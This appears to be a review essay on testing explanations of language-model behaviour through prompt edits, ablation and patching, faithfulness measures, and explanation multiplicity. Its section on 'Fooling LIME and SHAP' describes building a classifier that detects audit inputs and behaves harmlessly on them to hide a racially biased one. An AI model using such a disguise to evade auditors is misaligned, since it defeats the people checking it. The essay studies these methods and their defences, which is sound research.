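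These wide margins are sensible because, with 30 answers before and after an edit, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. A 50-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a change of up to 15 points doesn't show that an edit has no effect.

### How well models judged the claims

Karvonen and colleagues gave three strong models the original conversation and a claim about Gemma, then asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some tests, the models could also use one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features. The table gives each model's AUC for telling true claims from false ones.

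| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

Opus correctly judged nearly three-quarters of the claims using only the conversation. None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini much worse at judging the claims. The false claims are hard to reject because each comes from a hypothesis that the investigator thought worth testing.

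The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited property and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The causal link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which made Opus more confident that the change would have no effect.

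Models can learn to make these predictions about themselves. After training on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, two Qwen models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUC. This doesn't seem to depend on special self-knowledge, because a different model trained on the same claims about the smaller Qwen did equally well. Training the Qwen models to write full explanations was less successful. Their explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

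The benchmark covers only behaviours that a fairly clean edit can change. Anyone who can run the model could test such an edit directly, so the scores are mainly useful for judging how far to trust an explanation when no such test is possible.

### When an edit changes too much

Most edits are less precise than renaming a parameter and may change more than one thing. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues had an agent redo each edit from a written description. About one in eight of Gemma's claims failed this check. Of those that passed, about one in ten still involved an edit that had changed more than one thing. An effect that appears under only one wording of an edit may come from the wording, so trying several wordings is useful, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for gender in their hiring study.

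Language models often change more than they are asked to when they rewrite text. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score the quality of answers, shows this by having a language model change one property of an answer and then change it back. The scores do not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have changed something else. Comparing the two rewritten versions with each other corrects for this, because both contain the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. To test "asap", one could have a model remove the word and then restore it, and compare the two rewritten messages instead of using the original.

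Another remedy is to compare the edit with a random or meaningless edit of the same size, as Gao and colleagues did when they deleted random words. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison for descriptions of medical cases. For every edit, it generates a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. This works well for small edits but not for very large ones. Rewriting cases in "colorful" language changed a median of 53% of tokens and up to 571%, counting insertions. When the paraphrases missed their target, they always changed too few tokens, which could make the real edit's effect look larger than it is. The shortfall was usually small.

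Edits that should make no difference are also a useful comparison. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compares the effect of inserting logical faults into papers with the effect of harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling. People who checked the faulty versions judged 88% of the edits correct and 91.3% plausible, so roughly one edit in eight did not work as intended.

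### Evidence from removing shortcuts

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit prompts to correct a model's answers. If a known property influences the model, they create a version of the prompt for each value of the property and average the model's predictions across these versions.

In one task, six open models with 1.5 billion to 12 billion weights graded solutions to maths problems. Each prompt ended with the user saying that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect or that they were unsure. When these opinions were mostly misleading, the models had an AUC of 0.113, meaning they usually scored incorrect solutions higher than correct ones. Averaging the scores over the three opinions raised the AUC to 0.609. The solutions had not changed, so the user's opinion had a large effect on the grades.

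Changing someone's gender in a biography is harder than replacing a sentence at the end of a prompt, which is an exact edit. Claude Opus changed the names, pronouns and other gender cues, and Claude Sonnet checked the result. Automatic checks then rejected versions with the wrong gender markers or a large change in length. The researchers had trained the models on data in which 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women, then tested them with the pattern reversed. Averaging over the edited biographies raised the AUC for telling the two jobs apart from 0.271 to 0.930, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data. This suggests the edits changed most of the gender cues without damaging the information about people's jobs.

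The maths task also shows why a neutral value is hard to find. In some of the training data, the neutral-sounding "I'm unsure" followed 47.5% of correct solutions and only 2.5% of incorrect ones, so it was strong evidence that a solution was correct. When Matton and colleagues set every prompt to "unsure", the models' probabilities were off by an average of 0.447. Removing the opinion reduced this error to 0.312, and averaging over all three opinions reduced it to 0.153. A test that compares a condition with a single "neutral" wording could therefore give the wrong size for the condition's effect. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the classifier's own predictions to determine which contexts are neutral.

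### When answers vary between runs

Random variation can look like a causal effect. Suppose a model marks a message urgent 80% of the time, with or without the word "asap". If an experimenter samples one answer to each version, the two labels will still differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Experimenters can account for this by comparing rates over many answers, as Karvonen and colleagues did, or by measuring how often the label differs between two runs of the same prompt and using that as a baseline.

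The number of answers needed per prompt depends on the task. Rorseth and colleagues took up to ten answers per prompt from three commercial models and used the majority result. The accuracy of their rules barely changed with the number of answers, probably because short factual answers are fairly stable. Long answers vary more, and two samples from the same prompt can differ in wording and structure.

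In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) run the model on the same answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the edited one, and compare the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Because the answer is fixed, random sampling can't cause any difference between the two runs.

They applied this to moral dilemmas in which the user suggested that a story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model's verdicts from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the model mentioned it in only 113 of 500 answers. Comparing probabilities can also reveal the suggestion's influence on answers that don't mention it.

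This method measures only the effect on each token, given the text before it. If an edit would have led the model to start its answer differently, the comparison shows the change at that point but not the answer that would have followed. Finding out how often the behaviour label changes still requires sampling new answers.

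## Testing a rule by changing internal activations

To find which part of a model carries a property's effect on the answer, researchers keep the prompt fixed and change the model's activations. They either ablate an activation, replacing it with a neutral value, or patch it, replacing it with its value from another prompt.

### Two earlier studies of neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these descriptions first as predictions and then as causal claims.

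For the first test, they took 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had rated highly. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description, which gives an F1 of 0.56. For example, a neuron with the description "color-related words" did not respond to "magenta". The ratings did not reflect such errors because they were based on only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. If a neuron responds to "2000" but not to "2001", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" will get a perfect rating unless "2001" is in one of the ten passages.

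The second test used patching. GPT-2 XL might continue "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues patched groups of neurons with similar descriptions, on tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. On most tasks, patching neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as patching random ones. Patching neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept worked much better, so some neurons did carry the concepts. Patching a single neuron did not change the answer as predicted in any task.

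Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had more success with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many numbers, and the correct answer usually has the highest combined score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic from a list they wrote by hand.

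They then ablated all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The drop was partial, probably because other heuristics still supported the right answer. When they ablated neurons from several heuristics that applied to a prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of random neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

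### MechaRule

Nikankin and colleagues had to think of the heuristics themselves. Sovrano and colleagues automate that step in a method called MechaRule, which has four stages:

1. Learn a rule for success. A language model compares correct and incorrect answers and proposes predicates, such as "the result is between 175 and 200". RuleSHAP combines these with a few handwritten predicates into rules that predict when the model succeeds.
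2. Shortlist activations. A fast approximation based on gradients estimates how much each activation matters.
3. Ablate the shortlisted activations in nested groups, and narrow the groups down to single activations that change many answers.
4. Learn a second rule for each of these activations. RuleSHAP runs again, this time to predict which answers will flip when MechaRule ablates that activation.

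The first rule divides the prompts into those that match it and those that don't. MechaRule also treats originally correct and originally wrong answers separately, so that every flip in a test goes the same way. If δ₊ is the flip rate among matching prompts and δ₋ is the flip rate among the others, then

strength = the larger of δ₊ and δ₋

selectivity = δ₊ − δ₋

Sovrano and colleagues call an activation an agonist if its strength is at least 0.2. If a rule correctly describes what triggers a heuristic, ablating the activations behind that heuristic should mostly affect prompts that match the rule, so the activations' selectivity should be well above zero. The table shows four single activations in Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on sums the model got right before ablation.

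| Activation | Matching answers broken | Other answers broken | Strength | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, first example | 97% | 100% | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| Layer 26, first example | 74% | 57% | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Layer 26, second example | 10% | 46% | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Layer 4, second example | 2% | 11% | 0.11 | −0.09 |

The model seems to depend on the first activation for every sum, rather than using it as a heuristic with a particular trigger. The paper gives flip rates for eight single activations, six of which affect non-matching prompts more than matching ones. Sovrano and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the search, so they may not be typical. However, MechaRule filters activations only by strength, and the main results do not separate the selective ones from the rest.

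Each of these activations also sums contributions from thousands of neurons in an MLP, so it is less likely to represent one narrow heuristic than a neuron in the two earlier studies.

### How the group search works

MechaRule tests activations in groups, much as Rorseth and colleagues suggested for documents. It discards a group if ablating all of it flips few answers, and otherwise splits the group in half and tests each half. To find k strong activations among N, an ideal search needs about

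k × log₂(N / k) + k

group tests, up to a constant factor. With 40 strong activations among 43,008, this is 40 × 10.07 + 40, or roughly 440 tests, about 1% of the number needed to test every activation singly. In one comparison on Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model, the real search took 2.63% as many ablations as exhaustive testing, or about 1,130. It found all 38 activations that exhaustive testing had found to break correct answers.

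In Qwen2-1.5B, the whole saving came from the group tests, because the shortlist still contained all 43,008 MLP output activations (28 layers × 1,536 entries). A stricter gradient-based shortlist might have removed important activations, since gradients and ablation gave very different rankings in Qwen2-7B. Of the 50 activations with the highest gradient scores in that model, 37 were in the last layer and none were in layers 3 or 4. Of the 50 with the largest measured effects, 42 were in layers 3 and 4. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that gradients favour activations close to the output, while ablation also finds earlier ones that later layers depend on.

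The search relies on strong activations still having a detectable effect when MechaRule ablates them as part of a group. Sovrano and colleagues checked this on arithmetic and on a second task about unsafe answers. For one rule in each setting, they tested every shortlisted activation individually. The table shows how many of the activations found this way also turned up in the group search.

| Strength when ablated singly | Arithmetic: breaking correct answers | Arithmetic: correcting wrong answers | Both tasks and directions |
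|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 233 of 364 | 10 of 141 | 447 of 791 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 134 of 143 | 6 of 54 | 215 of 274 |
| 0.5 or more | 89 of 89 | 8 of 12 | 129 of 133 |
| All | 456 of 596 | 24 of 207 | 791 of 1,198 |

Overall recall was 97.0% for the strongest effects and 66.0% for all effects. The search worked well for activations whose removal breaks a correct answer, but it missed most of those whose removal corrects a wrong one. This makes sense because removing hundreds of activations, including the one that matters, will break an answer at least as well as removing that one alone. Correcting an answer requires the rest of the calculation to keep working, so removing a large group can fail to correct it even if the group contains an activation whose removal alone would.

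### How much the arithmetic results show

MechaRule localised 485 activations in three models, and 241 of them have a second rule with an MCC of at least 0.70 on held-out prompts.

| Model | Sums solved | Activations localised | Good second rules | Correct answers that some ablation breaks | Wrong answers that some ablation corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
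| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |

Nearly half of the good rules come from GPT-J, which can hardly do arithmetic. The held-out scores for Qwen2-7B are also puzzling. On held-out prompts, 114 rules reached 0.70, but only 41 did when Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored the rules on all the prompts. Rules usually fit the prompts used to select them better than new ones, so the held-out count would normally be lower. Perhaps the held-out prompts were easier, or too few for a stable score.

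Some of the 485 candidate activations may not be strong. MechaRule estimates each flip rate from at most 64 prompts and keeps an activation if the upper end of the confidence interval reaches 20%. Seven flips in 64 prompts are enough, so the second layer 4 activation above passed with an observed strength of only 0.11. A search meant to avoid missing strong activations should be this lenient, but a second test on new prompts would show which candidates reach the threshold.

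The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because they count an answer as broken if any one of the single ablations breaks it. In Qwen2-7B, ablating the first layer 4 activation alone breaks nearly all the answers. Weak effects could also add up to a high figure. If ablating each of 135 activations broke an independent 2% of answers, the combined figure would be 1 − 0.98¹³⁵, or about 93%. The figures for corrected answers are also combined this way, so to match them an operator would need to know which activation to ablate for each sum.

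Sovrano and colleagues do not report results for a set of randomly chosen activations, which would be the obvious comparison. The exhaustive tests partly make up for this. Only 38 of the 43,008 activations in Qwen2-1.5B reached the threshold for breaking correct answers, so a random activation would almost never do so. But these tests don't show how many answers a random set would break together, or how well RuleSHAP could predict the flips.

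The controls instead vary how MechaRule divides the prompts. Over both tasks, dividing them by learned rules led to 399 good second rules, and grouping them by the similarity of the model's internal states, without rules, led to 342. Rules learned from shuffled labels led to 124, a high number given that these rules should be meaningless. The learned rules helped MechaRule find more activations but did not make the second rules better on average. With learned rules, 27% of the second rules were good, compared with 51% with shuffled labels.

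A second rule might also fit well because the model gets some answers right by only a narrow margin. If sums with large results were like this, almost any disturbance would make those answers wrong, and "the result is above 175" would predict the flips for many unrelated activations. The rule would then describe the answers but reveal little about the activation. MechaRule also never edits a sum to see whether the ablation stops having an effect, so it doesn't test whether the rule's condition matters. The ablation is a causal test of the activation, but the second rule has only predictive relevance.

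Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that ablation gives evidence of necessity, not sufficiency. Nikankin and colleagues tested sufficiency by ablating everything except their chosen attention heads and MLPs, which preserved 96% of the model's performance by their measure. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoder features, using a subject-verb agreement task. In a small Pythia model, about 100 features and autoencoder error terms accounted for most of the performance, while accounting for half of it with neurons took about 1,500. The comparison is not entirely fair, because error terms are much larger units than neurons.

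MechaRule's main experiments also change activations only while the model generates its answer, so they miss activations that matter only while it processes the prompt. Sovrano and colleagues found no reliable activations this way on a supplementary task about whether one sentence implies another, and had to intervene during prompt processing as well.

### Values that no prompt produces

Ablation can put a model into a state that never occurs naturally. If an activation is 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the other half, replacing it with its average sets it to 5, a value that later layers have never received. The model's answer might then change because 5 is unusual rather than because the model has lost information.

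Sovrano and colleagues checked this on Qwen2-7B by replacing activations with the observed value closest to the average. They found 50 activations with second rules, compared with 135 in the main experiment. Many of the 135 seem to depend on the choice of replacement value, though the two runs are not exactly comparable because the main experiment used a separate average for each position in the answer.

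Even a value taken from a real prompt may be unnatural in combination with the rest of the model's state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes two ways this can mislead. An unnatural state can trigger a hidden pathway, a calculation that the model never performs on ordinary prompts. An intervention can also seem harmless on the prompts tested but change the model's behaviour on others.

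Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching can activate such a pathway. Researchers often patch only one direction v in an activation vector. If p(A) and p(B) are the components of the activations for prompts A and B along v, patching from A into B gives

patched B = B + [p(A) − p(B)] × v

Suppose prompt A is "The Eiffel Tower is in", prompt B is "The Colosseum is in", and part of the model has an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second would push the model towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is zero for both prompts. (The numbers are invented.)

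| Activation | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Push towards "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | none |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 | none |
| B after patching along v | 0 | 1 | yes |

Let v point equally along both coordinates, so v = (0.71, 0.71). Then p(A) is 0.71 and p(B) is −0.71, so patching adds 1.41 × v, or (1, 1), to B. This makes B's second coordinate positive, so the model may answer "Paris". A researcher would conclude that v represents the landmark's location, although this part of the model plays no role in either normal answer. Patching each coordinate separately would reveal the mistake, because neither patch changes the answer by itself.

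Makelov and colleagues expect this illusion to be common in MLPs, because the matrix that produces an MLP's output ignores many directions in the MLP's internal activations. They found an example in a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Distributed alignment search, the automated search for directions used in tests of causal abstraction, found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that held up under further tests, so patching a direction does not always mislead. MechaRule avoids this illusion because it ablates fixed coordinates and does not search for directions.

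*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measures how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways. The researchers planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt. On a task about gender, distributed alignment search then achieved 81% to 100% of its successes mainly through these pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units operating outside their normal range. This is reassuring, although the measure could miss a pathway that many units share.

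### Backup components

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top-ranked next word. They then ablated one attention layer and measured the contributions again.

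In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. Suppose a layer adds 3 points to the score of "baseball". If ablating it makes a later layer add 2 extra points, the score falls by only 1, so the first layer seems to contribute a third of what it actually does.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would have done, even though ablation also removes information that later layers use. The model compensated only partly, so ablation still lowered the score on average. More surprisingly, the model had learned to compensate without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

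A backup component may do little until the main one fails, unlike the second cue in a message with both "asap" and a deadline. MechaRule would probably miss a pair of activations that back each other up. Ablating both in one group would flip many answers, but the search would then split the group and discard both activations, because ablating either one alone would flip few answers. To catch such pairs, an experimenter could test activations two at a time, or hold the later layers at their original values while ablating the first activation.

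### Striking features and important ones

Features that closely track a concept can still have no effect on the model. In the experiments in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), up to 77% of the features that a poor autoencoder recovered, judged by correlation, had no causal effect, compared with 9% for an excellent autoencoder.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes five stages for studying a feature: state hypotheses in advance, extract features, test them by intervention, repeat the tests under new conditions and evaluate the features in use. Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small with the "Mary and John" task, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were very active when a particular name was the right answer and much less active when the same name was the wrong one. The ratio between the two activity levels measures a feature's selectivity, whereas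 MechaRule's measure of selectivity compares the effects of ablation.

Ablating a feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one, measured in the model's raw scores. Among the ten features tested, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. For example, the "Sid" feature was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer, but ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.34, compared with 1.16 for the "Jane" feature, which was 19 times as active when Jane was the right answer.

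With only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The effects also varied between experiments. In a later experiment on the same kind of prompt, the "Sid" feature had an effect of 0.85, close to that experiment's average of 0.89. The study shows that highly selective features don't always have large effects, but not that they are generally less important.

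With the 15 most selective features ablated together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. However, most of these features respond to different names, so ablating all 15 may remove only one or two that matter for any given prompt. The high accuracy is therefore not very surprising.

Changing the wording had a clearer effect. Munigety rewrote the prompts in the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore still detect a name well but have much less effect on the answer, so a rule based on a feature's effects should be tested on more than one form of prompt.

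In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) introduce Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, which examines how a feature's effect varies between prompts. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. Of 10,632 features selected for their role in recalling a city's country, only 25 changed the scores in roughly the same direction each time. Only three of the 239 features selected on tasks that involve copying, translating or following rules in the prompt did so. For many of the others, they found no clear pattern.

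The study also compares removing chosen features with removing random ones, a kind of control that MechaRule lacks. In one task, the prompt sets up arbitrary rules, such as that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". Removing nine features that were almost always active during this task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts the model had originally got right. When Hoang and colleagues instead removed nine random features that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 such sets. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 such comparisons, though the gap was small in one of them (95.7% against 98.3%).

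Features can therefore be important to a task without having a consistent effect on particular words. A feature that helps with copying should behave this way, since ablating it might lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A rule could still predict that ablating the feature will make the answer wrong, but not which wrong answer the model will give.

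## How an explanation can predict well and still be unfaithful

An explanation can match a model's outputs and sound sensible without describing how the model produces them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

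Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on people's judgements of an explanation, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model. Tests shouldn't rely on the correct answers either, because a faithful explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. If an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is also only weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, although the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

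Measuring fidelity requires neither opinions nor correct answers. But fidelity measures faithfulness only if two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests rely on this assumption. It fails for the program that applies OR to two cues and the one that counts them, which always give the same answer but compute it differently. J-Miner's text reader is also a reason for caution, because it predicted verdicts better while getting more of the internal evidence wrong. A rule that gives different answers from the model can't be an exact account of it, so low fidelity is stronger evidence against a rule than high fidelity is for it.

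Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging faithfulness as a yes or no. Because an explanation simplifies the model, a critic can always find an input where the two diverge. They propose grading how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, but leave the choice of measure to others. Flip rates and interchange intervention accuracy are possible measures. Any such grade should come with a description of the inputs it covers, because an average of 90% is compatible with the explanation always being wrong for some group of inputs.

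### Many explanations fit equally well

Suppose every message containing "asap" in a sample of 1,000 also mentions a deadline. The rules "contains 'asap'" and "contains 'asap' AND mentions a deadline" then give the same output for every message in the sample, so they get the same score on every measure of fit. Their outputs differ only for "asap" messages without a deadline, which the sample doesn't include.

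Ties like this are very common. Ten yes-or-no predicates have 1,024 possible combinations. If a sample contains only 200 of them, a rule can output yes or no for each of the other 824 without affecting its score, so 2⁸²⁴ rules (about 10²⁴⁸) are tied. Preferring short rules eliminates nearly all of them, but several short ones may remain. Near-ties are also a problem. RuleSHAP and RuleFit fitted almost equally well but differed greatly in how often they found the planted rule.

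Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that list every small decision tree or rule set whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. If every entry on such a list mentions a deadline, that is better evidence than a single rule, but still only about what predicts the language model's behaviour.

New inputs can decide between rules that disagree somewhere, but not between explanations that agree on every possible input. For example, "exactly one of p and q is true", known as XOR, can be calculated in at least two ways:

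(p OR q) AND NOT (p AND q)

(p AND NOT q) OR (q AND NOT p)

Both formulas are right on all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether looking inside a network reveals which formula it uses.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the units and connections that works without the rest. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate formulas and searched for parts of the network that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. This gave 159 perfect matches, including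 some for each formula, so even an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% did not single out one formula.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with formulas. Training the network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

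These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because they include every circuit that works, not just the smallest, so some circuits may differ by only one unnecessary connection. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks are very unlike language models. Still, preferring simpler explanations would not always solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two minimal explanations that are equally simple because a symmetry of the model turns each into the other.

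One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation helps people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues attribute this view to Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* defends searches for directions against the charge that they can succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues also object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. This view is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model, but two explanations that have passed every intervention so far may still predict different results for the next one.

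Another response is that many competing explanations may be versions of the same one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from those found with common tokens, but the connections found with one group also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that models have redundant pathways and that the search algorithm picks among interchangeable circuits.

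*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis instead of the tokens and found much less agreement. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, using thousands of combinations of settings from published work. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as that the behaviour comes from a few components in late layers. Statements were produced for 7,561 combinations, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour comes from early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it comes from late layers. The circuits did not seem interchangeable either, since their behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

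Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still pointed to different layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The two studies are compatible because one method could return interchangeable circuits while different settings return different ones. Both used small, old models, and Mahale tested only one task.

### Deceiving LIME and SHAP

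An explanation method can also be wrong because someone has designed the model to mislead it. LIME and SHAP change parts of an input and observe how the output responds. The altered inputs often look artificial, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building a classifier in two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case

e(x) = g(x) if x looks artificial

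Here f is the biased classifier that someone wants to hide, and g is a harmless one. Slack and colleagues trained a standard classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones, which they made by altering real cases in the way that LIME or SHAP would.

One of the data sets covers 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased classifier labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The harmless classifier used a made-up feature unrelated to race. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and the made-up feature 0 without the disguise. With the disguise, it gave race 0 and the made-up feature 0.42. LIME then ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant, although the classifier still judged all of them by race.

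The bias was harder to hide from SHAP, and hiding it meant giving up some of the bias on real cases. The disguise stopped SHAP from ranking race first for 84% of defendants, but the disguised classifier agreed with the biased one on only 91% of real cases. On the other two data sets, agreement was 75% and 80%.

An auditor could use the same kind of detector to check whether the test inputs can be distinguished from real ones. If the auditor's best detector can't tell them apart, a disguised model will probably struggle to as well. The attack on LIME worked only when the detector was fairly accurate, with an F1 above about 0.8. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence. RuleSHAP avoids this problem because Sovrano fills in missing cases with the model's answers to real topics.

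Slack and colleagues attacked classifiers for tabular data, but related problems affect text models. Jacovi and Goldberg describe work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained text models to copy another model's predictions while producing different explanations. Mahale cites Hsia and colleagues, who found that two common scores for explanations can rise without any change in the predictions or the explanations. The scores measure what happens when one removes the most important parts of an input or keeps only those parts.

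In principle, the two-part trick should also work for a large language model, since a message with randomly deleted words is easy to recognise. Garbled edits can also mislead without any intent to deceive, and they might have done so in Zhang and colleagues' tests of phrases.

### Fit, length and Rudin's objection

Short rules are easier to read but leave more out. Vidal and Ferry express the usual compromise as minimising the sum of a rule's disagreement with the model and a penalty for its complexity. The table shows how this might work for the model that marks 200 of 1,000 messages urgent. The numbers are invented.

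| Rule set | Messages it fires on | Of those, marked urgent | Precision | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clause | 105 | 100 | 95% | 89.5% |
| 5 clauses | 175 | 160 | 91% | 94.5% |
| 20 clauses | 210 | 190 | 90% | 97.0% |

If the penalty per clause is 0.5 percentage points of disagreement, the three totals are 11, 8 and 13, so the learner chooses the five-clause rule. With a penalty of 2 points it chooses the one-clause rule, and with 0.1 points it chooses the twenty-clause rule. The penalty reflects how much someone is willing to read, not how the model works, so the choice of a five-clause rule doesn't show that the model itself checks five things.

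The details that a simplification leaves out may matter more on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares models with simplified versions, for example ones that keep only the main components of the query and key vectors in attention. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar data but less so on new kinds of data, such as code in programming languages absent from training. The originals often performed better on the new data than the simplified versions suggested.

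Rudin (2018) argues more generally, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that if an explanation always agreed with the model, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and since people can't tell which ones, Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

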